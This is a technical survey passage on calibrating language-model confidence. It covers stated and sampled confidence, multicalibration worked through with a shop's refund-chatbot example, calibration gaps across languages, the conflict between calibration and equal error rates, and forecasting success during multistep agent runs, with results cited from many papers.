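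The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, which works even on models that don't reveal their probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given date. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

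The paper presents these results as a ranking of calibration, but a Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly. Its separate comparison of average confidence with accuracy is more informative about calibration. Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books. The best models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that.

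An evaluator can measure confidence without asking the model to state it, by sampling several answers to the same question and using the share that agree as the confidence. For a long answer, the evaluator can check how many of the other samples support each claim. This works when errors are random, but if a shop's chatbot misstates the returns policy every time, the wrong answer gets full confidence. The measure is therefore least reliable for the systematic errors that matter most to a shop.

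A separate predictor estimates whether a finished answer is right. Developers can ask the same model or another one whether a claim is true and use the probability of "true" as the score. They can also train a predictor on answers that people have graded.

For a long answer, "80% confident" could mean an 80% chance that everything is right or certainty that 80% of it is right. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose giving a confidence for each possible score instead, such as a 60% chance of four out of five and a 30% chance of three. They compared methods of estimating confidence on five models that are now old. For factual questions with long answers, agreement between samples correlated with answer quality at 0.47, compared with 0.16 for repeated self-evaluation and 0.01 for the probability the model assigned to the text.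 For open-ended explanations, self-evaluation did slightly better than agreement (0.27 against 0.25).

An evaluator should say which kind of confidence a calibration score describes, since a model can do well on one kind and badly on another. Developers often report no calibration scores at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

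### Errors that cancel in the average

A good overall ECE can hide large errors in opposite directions. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example in answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to computer security questions. A separate predictor estimated the chance that each answer was right. After correcting these estimates by topic, they looked at the answers with an estimate between 70% and 80%.

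| Answers in the 70–80% bin | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible options | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| The rest | 76.4% | 90.6% |

When the model had seriously considered more than one option in its reasoning, outcomes that the predictor estimated at about 76% occurred no more than half the time. Checking only the whole bin would miss this error, because the predictor appeared well calibrated there.

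The samples are small, with 53 answers in the last row and 34, inferred from the percentages, in the row above it. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure in that row runs from about 34% to 66%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Fedorova and colleagues present this bin as an illustration, though, and other bins may have smaller gaps.

### Multicalibration, step by step

Multicalibration requires a system to be calibrated, at every confidence level, within every one of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. Let g be a group and v a confidence level. The group's calibration error is:

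K(g) = sum over v of (share of g's answers with confidence v) × (v − their accuracy)²

Perfect multicalibration means K(g) is zero for every group. In practice, developers set a tolerance α and require K(g) × (g's share of all answers) to be at most α. This requirement is weaker for small groups. If α is 0.01 and a group makes up 1% of the answers, K(g) can be as high as 1, which allows any confidence at all. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration, accordingly gives its guarantee for collections of large groups.

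Iterative grouped histogram binning is a standard way to correct a system's confidences until they meet this requirement. It repeats three steps:

1. For each combination of group and confidence level, multiply the combination's share of all answers by its squared calibration gap.
2. Stop if every group is within the tolerance.
3. Otherwise, take the combination with the largest product and replace its confidence with its accuracy.

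Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three points, which could stand for three equally common kinds of question to the shop's chatbot. The chatbot always answers questions about returns correctly and questions about delivery and warranties incorrectly. Its initial confidence is 0.2 for returns, 0.9 for delivery and 0.2 for warranties. The shop chooses two groups, delivery questions and policy questions (returns and warranties), and sets the tolerance at 0.2.

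The product for the delivery group is 1/3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.27. Half the policy answers are right, so the product for the policy group is 2/3 × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.06. The delivery group is above the tolerance, so the algorithm changes that group's confidence to 0. The policy group is within the tolerance, so the algorithm then stops, although the confidence for returns questions is still only 0.2.

Suppose the shop adds a group for returns alone. The algorithm corrects delivery first, as before. The returns group then has a product of 1/3 × (0.2 − 1)² = 0.21, which is above the tolerance, so the algorithm raises the confidence for returns to 1. Only a small error for warranties remains.

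| | Initial confidence | Two groups | With a returns group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns (always right) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Delivery (always wrong) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Warranties (always wrong) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Brier score** | 0.497 | 0.227 | 0.013 |

A stricter tolerance would not have made up for the missing group. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would have changed the confidence for all policy questions to 0.5. Both original groups would then be perfectly calibrated, but the shop still couldn't tell the always-right returns answers from the always-wrong warranty answers.

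The example assumes the shop knows the true accuracy for each kind of question. In practice it has to estimate accuracy from labelled answers, and some combinations of group and confidence level contain very few, so the algorithm can fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues suggest correcting all of a group's answers at or below a given confidence, instead of those at one exact level, so each correction uses more data. Another method fits a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the original confidence and group membership. It is less prone to overfitting, but by itself it guarantees only that each group's average confidence matches its accuracy, not that the two match at every confidence level.

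### Results on biographies and on reasoning

Liu and Wu (2024) ran an early test on long text in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote biographies of 8,541 people, which Liu and Wu split into claims. They scored confidence in each claim by agreement between samples, by asking the model whether the claim was true, and by asking it for a rating from 1 to 5. They defined 77 overlapping groups from facts about the people, such as their sex.

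Liu and Wu found that ordinary recalibration worked well on average but badly for some groups. They used Platt scaling, which fits one curve to convert raw scores into probabilities for all groups. With Llama's agreement scores, the typical calibration error was about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst group, a ratio of 16. The squared calibration error in the worst group was 263 times the overall figure, because squaring exaggerates the difference.

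Adding group membership to the regression cut the worst group's typical error from 24 points to about 8. The worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance, but both methods were tested on the same groups, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the original error. Overall error also fell slightly. The one clear exception was Llama's own ratings, where ordinary recalibration gave a lower overall error but left much larger errors in the worst group. These groups describe the people in the biographies, so the results don't show whether confidence is equally reliable for different groups of users.

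Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by how the model had reasoned. A language model read each reasoning trace and answered fixed questions about it, such as whether the trace contained expressions of uncertainty or revisions of earlier claims. The table compares Brier scores after correcting confidences by topic, by reasoning and by both. The benchmarks TriviaQA and PopQA consist of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

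| | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Reduction from adding reasoning to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 11.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 15.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 12.4% |
| PopQA | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 4.5% |

Calibration error within topics was about the same with or without the reasoning groups, so the lower Brier scores came mainly from better separation of right and wrong answers. On three of the four benchmarks, grouping by reasoning alone did almost as well as grouping by both reasoning and topic. This suggests that the predictor's mistakes depended more on how the model had reasoned than on the topic.

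Reasoning text doesn't always accurately describe how a model reached its answer, but the method only needs the text to help predict errors. It also requires access to the reasoning and a set of labelled answers similar to those the system will give in use. The main experiments covered only one small model, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to larger ones.

### Gaps between languages

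Language is one of the easiest groups to check because it is visible in the text. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in more than 100 languages for models from eight families. In one test covering 15 languages, LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the others. Qwen3, which had much broader multilingual training, had a gap of only 1.6 points. Olmo3 was the exception, with a slightly higher ECE in English (28.7%) than in the other languages (27.2%).

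The direction of the error also varied between models. LLaMA3 was generally underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. A single rule such as "trust the model less outside English" would therefore make LLaMA3's calibration worse.

Some of the figures for individual languages need checking. In Chinese, LLaMA3 answered 23.1% of four-option questions correctly, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. These results and the reported ECE of 41.9% imply a Brier score of about 0.35, but the reported score is 0.196. The main finding doesn't depend on this case, since confidence separated right from wrong answers better in English for all eight families.

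A calibration gap between languages could mean that a model's confidence is less reliable in some of them, or just that the questions are harder for it there. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A model could therefore look badly calibrated for a group only because the group asks harder questions, or because the same questions are harder for the model when that group asks them.

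Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tried to separate the two explanations. The main test gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions that professional translators had translated into 16 African languages. AUROC, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Accuracy was about half as high in the African languages as in English.

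Grimbly then made two adjusted comparisons. The first kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. The gap almost disappeared, because confidence is also a poor guide to correctness on hard English questions. The second compared the languages on questions of equal difficulty, judged by how often other models got the English version wrong. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly measured difficulty and weighted the questions.

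Grimbly doesn't conclude from the second comparison that more than half the gap comes from weak confidence. A question that is easy in English can be hard in Wolof, and accuracy in the African languages was lower at almost every level of English difficulty. The study therefore can't determine how much of the remaining gap is due to difficulty. Evaluators should report the raw gap alongside an adjusted one, because matching accuracy can hide a real problem for users.

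Recalibrating with Platt scaling for each language cut the average African ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it didn't make confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Platt scaling applies an increasing function to the scores, so the order of the answers stays the same. Grimbly calculated what share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with the most confident, before its error rate exceeded its overall rate in English. The average was 7.6%, and recalibration left it essentially unchanged. If confidence had ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, the models could have answered 50.8%. A developer who reported only the improved ECE would therefore give the false impression that the system now served these languages well.

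### Which groups, and how many answers

The three-point example shows how much calibration within groups depends on the choice of groups. For text, Detommaso and colleagues suggest clustering similar questions or asking a language model yes/no questions about each one. The resulting groups help predict errors, but they may not be the groups a regulator or customer would care about. Fedorova and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, keeping topics where calibration matters for its own sake, such as medicine, and adding reasoning groups only because they improve the predictions.

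Developers can choose features instead of groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of machine learning models. The developer lists features such as age and country, and the software trains decision trees on them together with the model's prediction. The trees find combinations of these inputs where the predictions are off and correct the predictions. The software repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling. In live tests on 27 models, the method did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. The paper is not specific to language models, so these results are only indirect evidence about text.

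Small groups often look badly calibrated even when they aren't. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 20 answers with 80% confidence, the measured gap will be about 7 points on average by chance. With 200 answers it will be about 2 points. Anyone who compares the ECE of a large group with that of a small one will therefore usually find a disparity. Tax and colleagues handle this by dividing a group's error by the expected noise level. A calibrated model scores about 1.6 on average, so an error of 0.05 could be chance if it is twice the noise, but is strong evidence of a problem if it is 20 times the noise.

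Multicalibration can also need more labelled data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, if the number of groups can grow as the error target gets stricter, halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. With a fixed set of groups, the factor is four for both. Overlapping groups can still require a lot of data, since ten yes/no groups can divide the population into as many as 1,024 combinations.

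Multicalibration post-processing isn't always worthwhile. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* tested models on tabular, image and text data, and found that those with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) found that on some tasks, using all the data for training and ordinary calibration gives better results within groups than holding some back for a multicalibration step. It seems sensible to measure calibration in each important group first and correct it only if the gaps are larger than noise.

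To measure calibration within groups, an evaluator needs to know who belongs to which group. Guessing membership from names or writing style makes the groups look more alike than they are. For example, if two groups are the same size and the guesses are right for 80% of each, a true calibration gap of 20 points will be measured as 12, provided that wrong guesses are unrelated to how the system performs. Asking a sample of users to state their own membership avoids this problem, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

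Another approach is to search for badly calibrated cases without defining groups in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, train a model to place questions close together if the system's confidence errs in the same direction on them. Averaging the errors of neighbouring questions then reveals regions of overconfidence and underconfidence. They applied this method to 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 6 points higher than the overall calibration error. These regions held 41% of the test questions on average.

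The search can find a problem that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't identify its cause, and a region of similar questions need not match any group of people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chatbots. That training often harms calibration, so the pattern could differ in the products people use.

All of these checks also depend on correct labels for the answers. An automated judge that makes more labeling mistakes for some groups can create or hide a calibration gap. *Estimating accuracy from an audited sample* covers this problem, and *Errors and confidence across many steps* covers confidence that changes during an agent's run.

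### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

For arithmetic reasons, a system that is calibrated in every group will usually still have different error rates across groups. Suppose the refund classifier handles 100 claims from each of two groups. The base rate, or share of valid claims, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The shop wants a paid claim to be equally likely to be valid in both groups, so it requires a precision of 80% in each. It also wants customers with valid claims to face the same risk of refusal in both groups, which it sets at 20%.

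| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 50 | 20 |
| Valid claims paid (80% of valid claims) | 40 | 16 |
| Invalid claims paid (20% of all paid claims) | 10 | 4 |
| All invalid claims | 50 | 80 |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 5% |

Once the shop has fixed the precision and the miss rate, it has no freedom left. With base rate b, the false positive rate has to be:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

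If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the classifier never pays an invalid claim or never pays a valid one. Chouldechova described this version of the conflict, which concerns predictive parity (equal precision for yes/no decisions), in 2017 in work on predicting reoffending. This conflict was central to the COMPAS dispute.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the corresponding result for calibrated scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). Suppose scores are calibrated within each group, so that a group's average score equals its base rate b. Let s be the average score of valid claims and t the average score of invalid ones. Then b = b × s + (1 − b) × t, which rearranges to:

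b/(1 − b) = t/(1 − s)

If s and t were the same in both groups, the right-hand side would also be the same, so the base rates would have to be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every valid claim scores 1 and every invalid claim scores 0. Better training can shrink the differences in error rates but can't remove them while any uncertainty remains.

A shop that cares more about equal error rates can keep the calibrated scores and change how it uses them. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that adjusting the decision threshold with one number per group is enough for several fairness requirements, even when groups overlap. But two claims with the same chance of being valid can then get different decisions because the customers belong to different groups. Calibration seems the better priority when staff read the score and decide for themselves,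 since they need 80% to mean the same thing for everyone. When the system acts alone, its error rates more directly measure what happens to customers.

The same conflict affects a chatbot that replies only when it is confident enough. The base rate is then its accuracy, meaning the share of all questions it could answer correctly. If its accuracy were 50% in one language and 20% in another, and the shop required the same precision and miss rate as before, it would reply to 50% of questions in the first language and 20% in the second. Its replies would be equally likely to be correct in both languages, but customers would have to wait for staff on 80% of questions in the second language, compared with 50% in the first.

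## Errors and confidence across many steps

An agent may take 50 steps to settle one claim. A company that wants to step in before the agent pays the wrong person needs to know, during the run, how likely the whole run is to succeed. Confidence in individual answers or steps doesn't provide this.

### How step errors compound

Let q₁ be the chance that an agent gets its first step right, and let each later q be the chance that it gets that step right after getting all the earlier ones right. The chain rule of probability then gives:

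chance that all T steps are right = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps and a 37% chance of completing 100. The chance falls below 50% at step 69.

An agent that can repair its mistakes is much more likely to finish a long task. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes, it leaves an unrepaired mistake in only 0.1% of steps, so it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

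Multiplying per-step accuracies also gives the wrong success rate when steps depend on each other. The calculation needs each step's accuracy when all earlier steps were correct, but evaluators usually know only its average accuracy over all runs. Suppose half of a refund agent's claims are simple and half are hard, and it gets every step right on simple claims and 98% of steps right on hard ones. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, which suggests a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right in a row. The true figure is 57%, because it completes every simple claim and 13% of the hard ones.

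Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured this effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as wrong if it left the agent further from its goal, according to a planner built into the simulation. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong step, but the observed rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

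Forecasts of how agents will do on long tasks use similar reasoning. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that an agent's chance of failing might be constant for each minute that the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so 80% would become 64%. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that conclusion. In the example of simple and hard claims, the longer an agent has gone without a mistake, the more likely the claim is to be simple, so the average failure rate falls over time even though the rate for each kind of claim is constant.

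Zhao also found, in four experiments with two open-weight models, that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps that the short and long versions of a task shared. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work, but extrapolating step accuracy from short tasks could overestimate accuracy on long ones.

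### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Multiplying the confidences from each step can fail even if they are all perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that must succeed at both of two steps. The outcome depends on a fair coin flip that the agent can't see.

| | Heads | Tails | Product of step confidences | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps succeed together | Both succeed | Both fail | 1/4 | 1/2 |
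| Steps succeed in turn | Only step 1 succeeds | Only step 2 succeeds | 1/4 | 0 |

Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so an agent that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step. The product of these confidences is too low in one version and too high in the other. No other formula based only on the step confidences would be right in both versions, because the confidences are the same in both.

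For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing quantity is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example, the second term is ρ/4, which adds 1/4 when ρ is 1 and subtracts 1/4 when ρ is −1. With more than two steps, correlations between pairs alone do not determine the answer.

In practice, overconfidence may do more damage than dependence between steps. If an agent states 95% confidence at each step but is right 90% of the time, the product of its stated confidences over 20 independent steps is 36%, while the true chance that every step is right is 12%. When Lin and colleagues joined unrelated questions into chains of four, ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product over a chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence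 had about ten times as much effect as the correlation.

### What counts as a correct step

The result also depends on how the evaluator labels steps. The evaluator can judge each step by whether it achieved its local goal. If the refund agent from the first section opens the wrong customer's account, never notices, and does everything else correctly, it makes only one error by this standard. The evaluator can also judge each step by whether the task can still succeed afterward. By that standard, only the payment makes success impossible, because the agent could have returned to the right account at any point before it.

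Local labels are easier to assign, because a reviewer can usually judge a step from what the agent knew at the time. Labels based on whether success is still possible are closer to what the shop cares about, but they require knowing what could have happened next. An evaluator can estimate this by restarting the agent many times from the same point and recording how often it succeeds, but this takes a lot of compute and gives a probability of success instead of a yes or no.

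Lin and colleagues argue that labels of this second kind remove the problem in the coin example. This is true when the steps succeed in turn, because the run is bound to fail from the start and 50% is no longer a calibrated confidence for step 1, but not when the steps succeed together. In that case, success is still possible after each step in half of the runs, so 50% is calibrated for both steps and the product is still 1/4. Multiplying is unnecessary with these labels, since the label on the last step is the outcome of the run.

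### Checking confidence along the way

A more direct approach is to ask the agent, at several points in a run, how likely it is to complete the whole task. Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE) to score these forecasts. The evaluator chooses checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, such as every step, and pairs each forecast with the final outcome of its run. TC-ECE is calculated like ordinary ECE, with checkpoints in place of answers and the success rate of their runs in place of accuracy. It requires no step labels. However, pooling the checkpoints can hide errors that change direction during a run. Suppose a shop tests its agent on 100 claims, and the agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at every checkpoint. Fifty runs finish after the first checkpoint, and all of them succeed. The other 50 continue to a second and last checkpoint,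 and 20 of them succeed. The pooled success rate is 90 out of 150, or 60%, so TC-ECE is zero, although the agent was underconfident at the first checkpoint, where 70% of runs went on to succeed, and overconfident at the second, where 40% did.

| | Checkpoints | Forecast | Success rate | Forecast minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 100 | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| Second checkpoint | 50 | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
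| **Pooled** | 150 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The TC-ECE is zero, yet the agent is badly overconfident at the second checkpoint, where the shop has the most reason to intervene. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap at each stage, along with the number of runs that reached that stage. Checkpoints from the same run share an outcome, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole runs.

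They also recommend comparing the agent's forecasts with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. The baseline must not use the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is working. In one of their tests, runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time and runs that used all six succeeded 13% of the time, so a baseline given the final length would have had a large, unfair advantage.

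### Forecasts from four models

Lin and colleagues applied these checks to two models on HotpotQA, whose questions require searching for several facts, and two models in ALFWorld. The models could take up to six steps in HotpotQA and 50 in ALFWorld. Each gap in the table is the forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps | TC-ECE |
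|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 | 0.650 |

All four models were much more overconfident late than early, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. For both Qwen models, the pooled score averaged early underconfidence with late overconfidence. An agent can show this pattern without becoming more confident, because easy tasks finish early and the runs still going at step 45 are mostly failing. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 solved the easiest type of task 97% of the time in 16 steps on average, and the hardest type 14% of the time in 46 steps. The forecasts didn't account enough for how long the agent had already been trying.

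Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step-count baseline. In ALFWorld it was clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen3.5's forecasts and 0.76 for the baseline. Llama's forecasts scored 0.29, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so higher confidence tended to accompany failure. Llama's average forecast rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to more than 80% in the last ten, while the success rate of the runs still in progress fell. In HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the baseline did but were much worse calibrated, and the comparison for Qwen2.5 was inconclusive.

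The baseline had the advantage of learning from labelled runs, so Lin and colleagues also recalibrated the forecasts on such data. This reduced Llama's TC-ECE to almost zero, but only by turning its forecasts into a near-constant 11%, the success rate over all checkpoints. For Qwen2.5, recalibration cut TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Judged by the pooled score alone, both problems would have seemed solved.

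An agent can also be underconfident about its next action but overconfident about the whole task. Both ALFWorld models were underconfident about their individual steps throughout. All the long runs used small open-weight models, so it is unclear how far these results apply to the strongest current agents.

### Halfway through a search

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer searches by larger models. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered difficult research questions using up to 80 searches and page visits. Halfway through a run, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded, which gave an ECE of 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34.

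Confidence also predicted poorly which runs would fail. Its AUROC was about 0.60 at the halfway point and below 0.70 when a run was 90% complete, then rose to 0.85 at the last step. A developer who flagged every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would catch 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs.

The finding that calibration improved towards the end is compatible with the ALFWorld results because the two measure progress differently. Li and colleagues measured it as a fraction of each completed run, so every point includes both short and long runs. The ALFWorld results use step numbers, and only long runs reach step 45. A developer monitoring a live agent knows the step number but not the fraction completed.

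Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, where an agent abandons one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of web research questions, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs. Confidence had almost no correlation with the final result before the last switch, and a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 after it. This rise is only suggestive, because the last switch tends to come near the end of a run, when confidence becomes more informative anyway. A comparison with command-line coding tasks provides better support. Agents switched less often on these tasks because their actions change files, and the halfway AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

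For research tasks, the recommended approach is to let the agent finish and restart it if its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped. Restarting a search takes only time and money, but a refund agent may already have paid someone by the time it finishes, so a shop would need to run a check before the payment.

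### Methods that do better

Other methods improve on an agent's stated confidence by analysing the whole run, training the agent to forecast its results, or training a separate predictor.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which estimates whether a finished run succeeded. It uses logistic regression to calculate a confidence score from 48 features of the probabilities the model assigned to its words, such as how they changed between steps and how uncertain the model was at the start and end. Compared with the model's stated confidence, the method reduced ECE on GPQA from 0.454 to 0.102 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, it reduced ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the ECE improvement on HLE therefore came from lowering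 confidence on all runs.

The method transfers well between some tasks and badly between others. The table compares the ECE of calibrators trained on other tasks with that of calibrators trained on the test task.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 0.028 | 0.055 |
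| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| Seven other benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 |

Zhang and colleagues present the last row as evidence for a general-purpose calibrator. On GAIA, it was reasonably calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 that always stating 50% would give, so it was of little use for deciding which runs to trust.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the agent itself, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, to state its confidence at every step in ALFWorld. The reward was one minus the Brier score of that confidence, measured against the final result of the task. This reward is highest on average when the confidence equals the true chance of success. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training, while the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

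Much of this improvement came from lowering confidence to reflect how rare success was. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs are longer, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained models scored 0.044 to 0.054. The gain in the first three steps is more convincing. For those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the success rate among the most confident tenth rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

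Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training had made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not clearly better at telling these attempts apart. A shop could use such a forecast to send difficult claims to staff at the outset, but not to stop a bad attempt at a claim the agent can usually handle. In a second environment, TextWorld, training did help the agent tell attempts apart in the first few steps.

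A separate predictor can monitor the run instead. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes two classifiers, one predicting success and the other failure, that end a test run once either one's confidence is high enough. On three agent benchmarks, this saved 13–26% of steps, and 89–97% of the predictions were correct. Agents' measured success rates changed by only one or two percentage points on average. Some of the classifiers' features come from the benchmarks' reference solutions, which aren't available for a customer's claim.

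In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a version of the predictor without reference solutions on agents absent from its training data. The data were runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictor stopped a run at 95% confidence. Its predictions of success were usually well calibrated, but for gpt-5-mini they averaged 97% confidence and were right 78% of the time. Its predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were overconfident by 11 percentage points. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold.

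Errors like these could distort a benchmark. The predictor labeled 235 of gpt-5-mini's roughly 500 runs successful, but about 51 of those had failed. Counting them as successes would add about ten percentage points to the model's score, before subtracting any successes the predictor wrongly labeled failures. Cao found no general pattern of large differences between agents, and results on a second benchmark neither confirmed nor ruled out the two errors. Anyone who uses such a predictor on a new agent should therefore let a sample of its runs finish and check the predictions against the outcomes.

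In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) report better transfer to new tasks and models. Their predictor, Precog-RM, places actions and observations in a shared space where successful and failed runs separate. Simple classifiers trained for a single task reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. The better transfer is compatible with the failures for gpt-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, because a predictor can rank a new agent's runs correctly and still give confidences that are too high.

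### Finding the step that went wrong

A developer can't learn what to fix from a forecast of failure, and the visible failure often comes long after the original mistake. In ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5 and a fifth for Llama, and both models' average confidence in that action was about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, yet no more than 10% went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Hard tasks could also cause both the mistakes and the failures, so the figures don't show how many runs would have succeeded without the mistake.

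*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a way to separate original mistakes from inherited ones. The software maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps. A language model then scores each step from 1 to 5, judging most steps in light of the information they received. A step fails if it scores below a threshold. If any step it relied on also failed, the software marks the failure as inherited from the lowest-scoring of those earlier steps. If none did, the software marks the step as a root cause.

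Suppose a refund agent looks up the wrong order, calculates the refund from it and then writes to the customer. If all three steps score badly, the lookup is the root cause and the other two failures are inherited. If the calculation passes because it is correct for the order it received, the software would treat a bad letter as a new root cause. The rule also mislabels a new mistake as inherited when it directly follows another one, for example if the agent looks up the wrong order and also adds up the prices incorrectly.

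Guo and colleagues tested the method on 450 cases from customer service, data analysis and document processing. The method classified 63% of failed steps as inherited, so counting every failed step would greatly overstate the number of separate faults. That share may be somewhat too high, because the rule counts some new mistakes as inherited. They compared the method with simpler ones on 150 cases that experts had also labelled.

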